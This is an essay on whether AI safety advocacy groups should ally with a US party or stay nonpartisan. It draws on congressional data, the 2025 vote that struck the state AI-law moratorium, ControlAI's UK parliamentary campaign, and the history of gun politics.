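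*The Flood*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes a blunter argument that circulates among safety donors. According to this argument, Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can win against labor unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so a donor should either join that coalition or give the money to another charity. Leicht takes the argument seriously but thinks it exaggerates what extra money can achieve. Early spending helps politicians find a message on AI safety that suits them and that they will keep using under pressure. After that, most additional money goes to election fights, where opponents can offset it by spending less. He would rather see many separate safety groups, each able to talk to a different political camp.

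The Democrats' uncertainty about AI is another reason for caution. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) found only scattered proposals, mostly from the party's left, that had not caught on with other members. Later that month, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they backed Senator Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Democrats can move quickly, since several of their likely candidates made firm proposals after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. A group that allies with the party now might help write its position, but it would be committing itself before anyone knows what that position is.

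### The case for the Republicans

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, made the case for Republicans soon after the 2024 election in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He expected AI to advance faster during Trump's term than ever before, and he thought Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take its worst risks seriously.

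Ball argued that Democrats treat every policy as a chance to advance all their others. He drew this explanation from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups with specific demands and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that a federal standards agency issued under Biden. It advised companies to consult trade associations, environmental groups and affected communities, among others, about values ranging from civil liberties to the planet. Ball believed that this breadth crowded out technical work on catastrophic risk and had already turned many Republicans against AI safety. He thought a Republican administration could instead hire good scientists to study the worst risks with the AI companies. He called this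 an opportunity rather than a prediction, and said it would take effort and probably compromise.

Events have supported part of his argument. The administration kept Biden's testing institute, and its AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the risk framework. But Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing on the day the plan came out, which suggests that Republicans also attach other causes to AI policy.

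There has been less sign of the steady technical program Ball hoped for. One setback was Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), the order listed exceptions for subjects such as child safety but did not list catastrophic risk. In May 2026, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, complained in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that the administration had floated a ban on releasing models it judged unsafe and then quickly backed away. At the same time, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it. Leicht, who is no Democratic campaigner, also called the administration's policy erratic.

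In June Trump settled on voluntary review, which lasts 30 days according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later he called the safety warnings a hoax.

The case for allying with Republicans now depends less on the president than on other members of his party. At a House hearing in June 2025, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that anyone who felt no urgency about AI "is not paying attention", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked witnesses about the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. He has since introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting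 Act*, justifies the bill by citing models that can evade human oversight and speed up their own development. Moran's essay in the same series as Trahan's is titled "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely", so a safety group could approach him without asking him to give up the contest with China.

Republicans like these have already beaten their own leaders once, over the ban on state AI laws. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, 17 Republican governors told congressional leaders they supported Trump's budget bill but could not accept the ban it contained. Senator Josh Hawley was among the first to demand that the Senate remove the ban. Republicans had enough Senate votes to pass the bill without Democrats, so the ban would have passed if they had stayed united. These Republicans have not yet shown they can pass a safety law the president opposes,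 which is much harder than stopping a provision.

National conservatives, who put nation, faith and family ahead of free markets, might give these politicians a voter base. Many of them distrust AI companies because they fear mass unemployment, addictive products and rule by a technology elite with no loyalty to the country. Some see the ambition to surpass human beings as an offense against God. Janssen (2026) observed in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that by September 2026 Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were on the same side of the backlash against AI.

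Safety advocates disagree about how useful national conservatives would be as allies. Some on their forums would welcome anyone who wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, whatever the reason. Others doubt that nationalists would support a treaty with China, without which a US halt might only change who builds the systems. They also suspect that some nationalist complaints about AI would disappear if chatbots took the conservative side in cultural disputes, and they think investors close to Trump have more influence over him than nationalists do. National conservatives' distrust of the companies is probably more dependable than their interest in safety, so they seem more useful for blocking a favor to the industry than for designing an inspection regime.

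### How a party comes to take an ally for granted

An alliance gives a group influence only while the party fears losing its support. Party capture happens when the other party has no interest in competing for the group, as the political scientist Paul Frymer (2010) explained in *Uneasy Alliances*, a study of Black voters in American politics. Frymer argues that white swing voters decide elections, so politicians in both parties court them by keeping their distance from Black Americans. He cites Bill Clinton, a Democrat who took care to do this in his winning presidential campaign.

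Capture happens because a party weighs the support it would lose by refusing a group's demand against the support it would lose by agreeing. If the group has no other party to turn to, the party loses little by refusing beyond some disappointed supporters who stay home. It may lose moderate votes by agreeing, so it refuses, or promises something and delays it.

Frymer found the Christian right and gay and lesbian voters in a similar position, so capture can happen in either party. Smith's *The Electoral Capture of Gay and Lesbian Americans* (2007) applied the idea to the 2004 election, when 11 states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage. In all but Utah, the ban won by a wider margin than the presidential candidate who carried the state. These results are more direct evidence of the cause's unpopularity than of how the parties treated gay voters, but they help explain why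 Republicans did not court them. Capture can end, however. Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage in their 2012 platform, after public opinion had shifted toward it.

AI safety differs from these causes in two ways that should protect it for now. First, majorities of voters in both parties favor more regulation, so neither party has to choose between safety groups and swing voters. Spicer's appeal to Republicans also shows that at least some of them want to compete for the issue. Second, AI safety has few committed voters but may soon have a lot of money, since Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public. Donors can respond to neglect by withholding money or supporting a rival in a primary, whereas neglected voters may stay with a party because they dislike the other one even more.

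A formal alliance could weaken both protections. If safety groups gave only to Democrats, Republican candidates would have less reason to seek their support, and some would turn to the industry's donors instead. Democrats could then offer weaker laws for the same donations. A group that wanted the benefits of an alliance would need a credible way to leave it, such as announcing in advance which votes would end its support.

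### Sharing a party with other causes

A group that allies with a party has to accept the rest of the coalition and its priorities, even if the party values the group. This *bundling* has effects beyond the compromises that the partners negotiate. According to research that Protect Democracy reviews, as religious conservatives became more important in the Republican Party, its economic conservatives moved to the right on cultural questions, and the religious conservatives grew more hostile to taxes and big government. Safety advocates who spent a decade inside either party could come to share its positions on immigration or energy without anyone asking them to. The other party's voters would then have reason to distrust them on AI too.

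In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described catastrophic risk as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Its example was a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, spread its profits more widely and keep it from raising electricity prices. The bill did not define "safe". When Sanders announced it, he spoke at length about human extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and power bills. Environmental and labor groups have far more members than safety groups, so they are likely to win most disputes over the contents of a final bill.

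A party's larger coalition partners also disagree with one another. At the June 2026 convention of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, leaders demanded strong AI regulation, but unions also saw work for their members in building data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). A safety group that supported a ban on data center construction to please environmentalists could lose the support of the building trades unions over a measure that was never its priority.

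Coalition partners may push a safety group to oppose a safety bill. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte published the draft Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given the government's testing center more money, in exchange for overriding many other state laws on AI development. Leicht writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the preemption of state laws and ignored the safety provisions. He attributes this partly to the allies the group had gathered to defeat the moratorium on state laws. Most of them, including unions and child safety groups, would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

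Leicht liked the draft, but the group could reply that state laws were strong and that it expected better terms as public concern grew. Trahan's tougher proposals in December give some support to that expectation, though Congress has passed neither the draft nor those proposals. The coalition behind the advertisements included people from both parties, so a group that avoids a partisan alliance can still face demands from its partners. But a national party has many more partners, and a group can't choose among them as it can for a single campaign.

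### Can AI safety afford a second cause?

One writer on the advocates' forums thinks the movement has already taken on too many other causes. The writer imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. The astronomer testifies to Congress and raises money to deflect it, but also posts opinions about zoning. Those opinions may be correct, but listeners start to wonder how serious the threat is. The writer accepts that AI safety requires politics, since someone must pass licensing laws and sign treaties, and objects only to taking public positions on everything else. The writer argues that climate campaigners took up so many unrelated causes that skeptical Republicans came to see climate as part of a package they disliked. The writer also blames the industries that paid to make climate a left-wing issue, so it is unclear from this example how much the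 campaigners' own behavior mattered.

Several readers replied that the movement has suffered from keeping away from the left. One argued that safety advocates lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives, so many of them took jobs at AI companies and helped those companies race one another. The same reader thought AI would most likely lead to disaster by first giving a few people extreme power. On that view, campaigning for limits on corporate and government power is part of AI safety work.

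Other readers objected that much of the left doubts AI will change the world and regards it as a scam or a source of everyday harms. Sanders is a prominent exception, but a safety group that allied with the left would join a movement in which many people reject the group's main premise. It would also give up on Republicans who worry about advanced AI, such as Hawley and DeSantis, while their party holds the presidency.

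A reader of Transformer defended alliance with the populist left on different grounds. The reader suggested that people believe Sanders about extinction because he also fights for cheaper energy and secure jobs and clearly isn't advertising for the technology industry. Safety advocates, on this view, should trade support with the left to earn the same trust. This proposal conflicts less with the asteroid argument than it seems to. The astronomer gets nothing in return for opinions about zoning, but a safety group that supported a union's demand for notice of AI layoffs could ask the union to campaign for inspections of AI companies. The group might lose some conservative sympathy, but it would know in advance what it would gain.

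## What is the argument for staying out of party politics?

A safety group that belongs to neither party can keep working when power changes hands. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees of Congress while Republicans still run the federal agencies, and a group with allies in only one of them would struggle to get a testing law both written and enforced. A one-party network can also lose much of its membership in a single election. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network, which organizes Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) around green causes, shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the party lost the 2024 election, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

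A neutral group may also be easier to believe. Few legislators can judge a claim about what an AI model will be able to do next year, so they judge the person making it. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. On questions like these, legislators can easily dismiss an expert who has just campaigned against their colleagues. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that state legislators tended to defer to nonpartisan experts.

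Neutrality also removes the motive for opposition that Frances Lee described, because blocking a bill that isn't tied to either party gives members no advantage in the contest for power. They may still object to the bill's content, but the group can argue with them about that.

The argument depends most on how many votes a law needs. If one party can rarely pass important laws alone, a group that makes enemies in the other party hurts its own bill's chances.

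### How often does one party pass a law alone?

Lee and James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Utah, tested the common belief that today's disciplined parties force their programs through Congress. For their 2020 book, *The Limits of Party*, they listed what each majority party wanted and checked what it got. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) extended the record to 2024.

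They read the speeches that Speakers of the House and Senate majority leaders had given at the opening of each Congress since 1985. They added the bills numbered H.R. 1 to 10 and S. 1 to 5, which the chambers reserve for the majority's leaders. This gave them 312 priorities. They then traced each one to see whether it became law and, if so, how the majority got it passed.

Congress passed laws on 152 of the priorities, just under half. Curry and Lee sorted these laws by the route the majority took.

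| Route | What the majority party did | Share of the 152 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Backing down | Began with a partisan bill, then dropped disputed parts to win minority votes | 54% |
| Seeking broad support | Worked with the minority from the start | 33% |
| Steamroll | Passed a bill the minority strongly opposed, without significant concessions | 14% |
| Logroll | Combined its own priorities with some of the minority's | 8% |

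The shares add up to more than 100% because some laws took two routes. A steamroll rate of 14% equals about 21 laws in 40 years, or 7% of the majorities' priorities. The University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules* summarizes an earlier, stricter count that found only ten clear victories without the minority's support among 254 priorities.

Steamrolls also tend to need special procedures. Curry and Lee list seven since 2009, all passed while one party held both chambers and the presidency. Six used procedures that avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement, such as reconciliation. An AI testing rule would probably not qualify for reconciliation. The seventh, the Dodd–Frank financial reform of 2010, passed with help from a few Republicans when Democrats had 59 Senate seats.

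Advocates shouldn't expect much more from a friendly majority in the next two years. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee 2022), using data up to 2020, found that majorities got most of what they wanted on 35% of their priorities under one-party control and 15% under divided government. They got nothing on 43% and 51%, respectively, and a compromise on 22% and 34%. If Democratic leaders make AI safety a priority in 2027 under divided government, these rates suggest about an even chance of no law, and a better chance of a compromise than of a clear win.

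Disagreement within the majority party blocked more of these priorities than the 60-vote requirement did. Democrats' positions on AI range from reviewing models to banning superintelligence, so they could easily fail in the same way.

Curry and Lee's method has limits, because leaders may leave out of their speeches whatever they expect to lose, and deciding whether a concession was "significant" takes judgment. In 2025, without a single Democratic vote, Republicans passed a budget law that Curry and Lee call the most ambitious one-party law to date. Senate Republicans also won 577 of the 616 votes that divided the parties that year, according to Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026), though many of those votes were on nominations, not laws.

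The findings support bipartisan bills more strongly than they support neutral advocacy. More than half of the successful laws began as partisan proposals, so a group could act much like an ally of one party, helping the majority write a strong bill and then accepting concessions at the end. It would still need to learn which concessions would win minority votes, and a group that had stayed on good terms with the minority would already know.

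### Can an AI bill still pass quietly?

Some writers on politics think that advocates should avoid publicity as well as parties. In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (June 2021), the policy commentators Yglesias and Bazelon argued that Congress agrees on bills because the public isn't watching. On a famous bill, the rivalry that Lee described dominates, and primary voters may punish members who help the other party's president. When a bill is obscure, nobody tracks which party gains from it.

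The examples of laws that passed with little publicity include a 2015 rewrite of federal school policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a 2020 law against money laundering. Late in 2020 Congress also put $35 billion into clean energy research, in a measure that supporters did not present as a climate bill. Famous proposals on immigration and health care, however, failed. Yglesias and Bazelon advised groups that lack the votes to overcome the other party's opposition to do three things: present their cause as common sense, recruit members of Congress from both parties and help those members' staff with the details. They conceded that this is hard for groups whose donors want headlines.

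The theory may have cause and effect backwards. Reporters cover fights, so a bill that both parties like will often get little attention. Yglesias and Bazelon also picked their examples by hand. Curry and Lee's figures suggest that obscurity matters less than the theory implies, since important laws passed the Senate with 77% support on average, about the same as laws in general.

In December 2022 Congress reformed the 1887 law on counting presidential electors' votes, which Trump had tried to exploit after losing in 2020. Yglesias and Bazelon had thought that election reform was the most visible subject of all and that a compromise on it would probably fail. Two senators, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Susan Collins, led negotiations for more than a year. Amy Klobuchar, who is now drafting an AI bill with John Thune, led the final talks. The negotiators succeeded by limiting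 the bill to the 1887 law and leaving out voting rights and campaign finance. An AI bill could also succeed on a highly visible subject by staying narrow.

AI itself is no longer obscure. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trahan cites exit polls from November in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. A license requirement or a pause in development would attract national attention. But a provision to hire more staff for the government's testing center, or to define which accidents a company must report, could still pass with little notice, as the clean energy money did while climate change was in the news.

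Keeping quiet also has a drawback, because companies have the most influence when nobody else is paying attention. Their lobbyists read bills that voters never hear of. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for the safety group ControlAI. A safety group that wants something the companies oppose may need voters to notice, and the largest bipartisan vote on AI so far came after a very public fight.

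### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. In Curry and Lee's terms, this was an attempted steamroll. Companies including Microsoft and Meta made the ban their top priority, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

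To meet the rules for reconciliation, Cruz linked the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that states that regulated AI would risk their share of a $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress alongside the Republican governors. Unions, religious groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organizations also opposed it. If all 47 members of the Democratic side voted to remove it, they needed only four Republican votes for a majority.

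Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. She first agreed with Cruz on a weaker version that would last five years, but withdrew her support after advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists under that wording. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

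The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, accepts the policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that they staged a nearly unanimous vote to save face once the ban had lost. The one senator who voted no, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, was voting against every amendment. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about its catastrophic risks, also noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned those risks. The decisive Republicans talked about children, copyright, privacy, bias against conservatives and the power of large technology companies.

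People could oppose the ban for different reasons without ever discussing what the rules should be, but supporters of a testing law would have to agree on who does the testing, which models the law covers and what happens when a model fails.

The vote is good evidence for having advocates in both parties, but weaker evidence for strict nonpartisanship. Many of the groups that mattered were not neutral. The Heritage Foundation had credibility with Republicans because it is conservative, and Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* describes the last hours as a fight among conservatives. A neutral safety group could have given all these groups the same analysis of the ban, but it probably couldn't have replaced them.

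### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, relied on its neutrality in Britain and did well, up to a point. In December 2024 it began writing to members of the UK's legislatures, where it had no contacts, to offer them briefings on the risk of human extinction. It then asked each one to sign a public statement saying that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

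lgonza reports that 125 legislators had signed by May 2026, with 93 in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between its two chambers, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three employees did this work, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in the last Conservative government, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds among the supporters.

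For comparison, the climate campaign Zero Hour took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians, although Parliament had already passed a major climate law before it started. These comparisons come from a source sympathetic to ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped found and that works with ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. A signature is also a much smaller commitment than a vote.

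The campaign has led to some legislative proposals. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with help from ControlAI, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from the Labour, Conservative and Welsh nationalist parties sponsored it with him. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

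ControlAI thus won support from several parties without softening an alarming claim, but it has not got a law passed. This is partly because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons largely controls which bills get enough time to pass, so it can ignore backbenchers from every party, including its own. Individual members matter more in the US Senate, where seven Republicans could decide whether an AI bill gets a vote. ControlAI's method might therefore achieve more in Washington. In nine months there, the equivalent of about one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices.

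### Three objections, and two ways of answering them

Burnham's refusal illustrates the most common complaint about neutral groups, that politicians can ignore them without consequences. A strictly nonpartisan group can't threaten anyone's seat. It can offer research, draft text and briefings for overworked staff, which Yglesias and Bazelon call a "legislative subsidy". This helps a member who already cares about AI and has no time to write a bill, but does little to move one who sees no advantage in acting. The group can also publicize a bad vote, but that hurts the politician only if voters care about the issue, and a charity must take care that it doesn't become campaigning.

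Engaging with both parties gives advocates the electoral threat they otherwise lack. A group that spends money in elections can back a challenger against a hostile Republican in one district and a hostile Democrat in another, as Public First's committees set out to do in 2026. But each attack may damage the group's relationship with a legislator who survives. It also encourages the industry to spend more on the other side, which a policy briefing rarely does.

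Critics also say that consensus produces weak bills. Curry and Lee's table partly supports them, since the majority most often succeeded by backing down. When senators set out to reform how electoral votes are counted, the House Democrat Jamie Raskin called their first draft "not remotely sufficient". But compromise can also make a bill larger. In March 2020 Senate Republicans proposed about $1 trillion in pandemic relief, Democrats demanded more for hospitals and unemployed workers, and the final law spent $2.2 trillion because each party got its priorities. The draft Great American AI Act offered a similar trade between safety groups and companies.

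A neutral group can propose such a trade and explain it to both parties, but it has little to bargain with and may be tempted to ask only for what both already accept. Trahan now describes the testing and transparency rules in the FRONTIER Act as "table stakes", although they once seemed the most a Republican Congress would allow. A group that had limited its requests to what seemed possible in early 2026 would have been asking for too little by December. ControlAI avoided this mistake by asking for what it thought necessary and accepting that the government might refuse. Two-party engagement tries to change who negotiates by electing members of both parties who want stricter rules. That could produce a stronger compromise, but it would probably take several elections.

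Opponents may call a group partisan whatever it does, but a strictly nonpartisan group can answer that it has never endorsed a candidate. That answer will persuade few Republicans if most of the group's staff and donors are Democrats, so it also needs conservative employees and a record of criticizing Democratic bills. Without these, the group gives up its influence over elections and still doesn't gain a reputation for neutrality.

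A group that backs candidates in both parties can't claim to stay out of politics. Its best defenders are the Republicans and Democrats it has helped, who can vouch for it to their own colleagues. But opponents can add up its spending on each side. If it supports every candidate who favors testing rules, and more of those candidates are Democrats, it will support more Democrats even though its standard is fair.

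## What did gun rights and gun control groups gain and lose by taking sides?

Groups on both sides of the American gun debate have tried several of the strategies open to AI safety groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun owners' group, had supporters in both parties for about a century before it allied with the Republicans. Most gun control groups ended up close to the Democrats, but one also helped re-elect a Republican senator as a reward for voting its way.

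### How the NRA lost its Democratic friends

Union army veterans founded the NRA in 1871 to improve marksmanship. For most of the next century it trained shooters, ran competitions and worked with the federal government on military preparedness. Political scientist Matthew Lacombe's *Firepower* (2021) calls this its "quasi-governmental" phase. The NRA accepted some gun laws in those years and fought others. Historian Patrick Charles's *How Long Has the NRA Been Fighting Gun Control?* calls it a misconception that the gun rights movement began in the 1970s.

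The NRA's change of leadership in 1977 grew out of an argument about whether it should be in politics at all. In 1975 it had created a permanent lobbying arm under Harlon Carter. Two years later, officers who disliked this direction announced that the NRA would move its headquarters to Colorado Springs and give up political activity, according to *NRA-ILA Was Founded for You* in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom. Members who wanted to fight gun laws came to the annual meeting in Cincinnati and took control overnight. Illawarra Mercury's *How gun rights radicals took over the NRA* describes the old NRA as "thoroughly mainstream and bipartisan".

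The rebels had voted to fight gun laws but had not yet chosen a party. They did so in 1980, when the Republican platform opposed federal registration of firearms and the NRA endorsed Ronald Reagan. He was the first presidential candidate it had backed in 109 years, according to The Nation's *How the NRA Became an Organization for Aspiring Vigilantes (Part 2)*.

Lacombe explains the alliance by looking at the NRA, while another political scientist, David Karol, looks at politicians. Lacombe studied decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, he found that 80% of them promoted a shared identity for gun owners. The editorials called gun owners "law-abiding" and "patriotic" and called supporters of regulation "fanatic" or "Communist". Members who felt under attack wrote letters and voted, and this language suited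 the conservative movement that was gaining strength among Republicans. In *Coalition Group Incorporation*, a chapter of his book *Party Position Change in American Politics*, Karol (2009) uses the cases of guns and abortion to argue that party leaders often change position to bring a new group into their coalition. If both are right, the NRA built a bloc of voters and Republican politicians then sought its support.

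The NRA lost its Democratic allies only gradually after it sided with the Republican Party. According to The Week's *The surprising history of the NRA*, it graded politicians from A to F on their gun votes, gave money to those with the best grades and turned its members against the rest. Democrats could earn an A too. In 1986 Harold Volkmer, a Missouri Democrat, sponsored a bill to loosen the main federal gun law. He told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that it was the most important step for gun owners since the Second Amendment. The House, which had a Democratic majority, passed it 292 to 130. John Dingell of Michigan, one of the most powerful Democrats in the House, sat on the NRA's board until 1994, when he resigned after voting for a crime bill that banned some guns.

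In 2013, only four Democratic senators opposed a bill to widen background checks, and three of them had an NRA grade of A or A+, according to Mediaite's *Tucson Hero Patricia Maisch Shouts 'Shame On You!'*. One of the four resigned to become an ambassador, and Republicans defeated the other three by 2018. The NRA endorsed Ohio's Democratic governor, Ted Strickland, in 2010 but attacked him when he ran for the Senate in 2016, saying he had lost his way. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, counted $851,000 in direct NRA donations to Republican campaigns over two recent election cycles and just under $10,000 to Democrats.

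The NRA's choices explain only part of this. Many gun owners in places such as western Pennsylvania and Minnesota's Iron Range had been Democrats because of the party's ties to labor unions. Roll Call's *Why the Gun Issue Has Shifted (It's Not What You Think)* (2018) describes how, from the late 1960s onward, abortion, school prayer, civil rights and guns together drew them away from the party. As districts in these places began electing Republicans, the NRA would have lost Democratic allies even if it had endorsed nobody.

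### How gun control became a Democratic cause

Votes on gun control show the parties separating over the same years. The Democratic column includes independent senators who sat with the party.

| Measure | Democrats for–against | Republicans for–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Act, House, November 1993 | 184–69 | 54–119 | Became law |
| Assault weapons ban, House, May 1994 | 177–77 | 38–137 | Became law, expired in 2004 |
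| Manchin–Toomey amendment, Senate, April 2013 | 51–4 | 4–41 | Failed to reach 60 votes |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, Senate, June 2022 | 50–0 | 15–33 | Became law |
| New assault weapons ban, House, July 2022 | 215–5 | 2–208 | No Senate vote |

The figures for the 1990s come from ProPublica's *House Vote 564* and its companion page, *House Vote 156*.

The Brady Act required background checks on people who bought handguns from licensed dealers. It was named after James Brady, Reagan's press secretary, who was wounded in the 1981 attempt to kill the president. Brady and his wife, Sarah, were Republicans who campaigned for the bill for years. In 1991 its supporters won a key House vote with 40 more Democrats and 56 more Republicans than in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brady Bill OKd by House; Gun Lobby Set Back*. Brady called the bill "crime control", a label conservatives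 could accept. President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto, so the bill became law only under his Democratic successor, Bill Clinton.

The 1994 law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban passed the House by two votes, so it could not have passed without Republicans. The crime bill containing it then survived a procedural challenge in the Senate because six Republicans broke with their party, according to the Brennan Center's *The Political Perception and Reality of the Gun Rights Issue* (2021).

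That November Democrats lost both chambers of Congress. Clinton blamed the gun issue more than any other, according to The Opportunity Agenda's *Gun Politics and Narrative Shift*. Democrats had also raised taxes and failed to pass a health plan, so his explanation is hard to check, but many Democrats believed it. The House voted to repeal the ban in 1996, but the Senate did not. The ban's sponsors had agreed to a ten-year limit to win votes, and a Republican Congress let it expire in September 2004.

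Democrats then mostly avoided the subject. According to the political scientist Robert Spitzer (2024), most Democrats in the 2008 campaign still supported limited gun control but adopted the language of gun rights, while Republican candidates used the issue to prove they were conservatives. In 2009, with large majorities in both chambers, Democrats passed no gun control law. President Obama even signed a credit card bill with an amendment that let visitors carry loaded guns in national parks. Gun control groups had no other party to turn to, and this period looks like party capture.

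The murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 brought Democrats back to the issue. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote an amendment to extend background checks to gun shows and internet sales but exempt other private sales. The NRA at first called their deal a "positive development", according to Mother Jones' *Meet the 45 Senators Who Blocked Background Checks*, but then opposed it. Fifty-five senators supported the amendment, although the official count was 54 because the majority leader, Harry Reid, switched his vote so he could bring it up again. Even with the votes of all four Democratic opponents, it would have been one short of the 60 it needed.

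### Rewarding a Republican: the Toomey endorsement

That arithmetic helps explain why the political committee of Gabrielle Giffords's gun control group endorsed Toomey and Mark Kirk of Illinois in August 2016. They were two of the four Republicans who had voted for the 2013 amendment. Giffords, a former Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, founded the group with her husband, Mark Kelly, after surviving a 2011 shooting that killed six people. The committee was then called Americans for Responsible Solutions.

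Giffords and Kelly admitted that the choice in Pennsylvania was difficult. They said Toomey's Democratic opponent, Katie McGinty, would be "a consistent vote" for gun safety laws, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Toomey's gun-control stance wins support from Gabby Giffords' PAC* (2016). But their group wanted more congressional Republicans like Toomey, and other Republicans would have little reason to defy the NRA if gun control groups campaigned against them anyway. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $3 million supporting Toomey through his own super PAC. Toomey lost the NRA's endorsement.

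McGinty replied that Toomey had refused to reintroduce his bill after later massacres. Toomey had also voted that June against a broader Democratic bill on background checks. PoliticsPA's *PA-Sen* also included the objection that re-electing Toomey would help Mitch McConnell keep control of the Senate and block gun bills.

Toomey won by fewer than 87,000 votes. He lost the four counties around Philadelphia by 56,000, while Trump lost them by nearly 180,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Pat Toomey and Trump diverged on their paths to victory*. Toomey's work on background checks was part of his appeal to suburban moderates, so the Giffords endorsement probably helped. But police unions also supported him, and nobody can say whether he would have lost without Giffords.

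Toomey's reelection harmed gun control less than critics feared. Republicans finished the election with 52 Senate seats and would have kept their majority without his. He voted to confirm all three of Trump's first-term Supreme Court nominees, who later joined a major ruling against gun laws. All three would have been confirmed even if a Democrat had held his seat, though Brett Kavanaugh would have needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Gun control also gained little. Toomey voted for the 2022 gun law, but it passed with five votes to spare, and his own plan to require background checks for all sales at gun shows and online has never come as close to passing the Senate as it did in 2013.

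Other races that year gave Republicans mixed signals. Giffords's group withdrew its support from Kirk after he made a derogatory remark about his opponent's heritage (Washington Times, 2016), and he lost. In New Hampshire, gun control groups campaigned against Kelly Ayotte, a Republican who had opposed the 2013 amendment, and she lost by about 1,000 votes. A Republican from a closely divided state could conclude that voting for background checks would not prevent reelection, but one from a safe state, whose main danger was a primary, had no such reason to switch.

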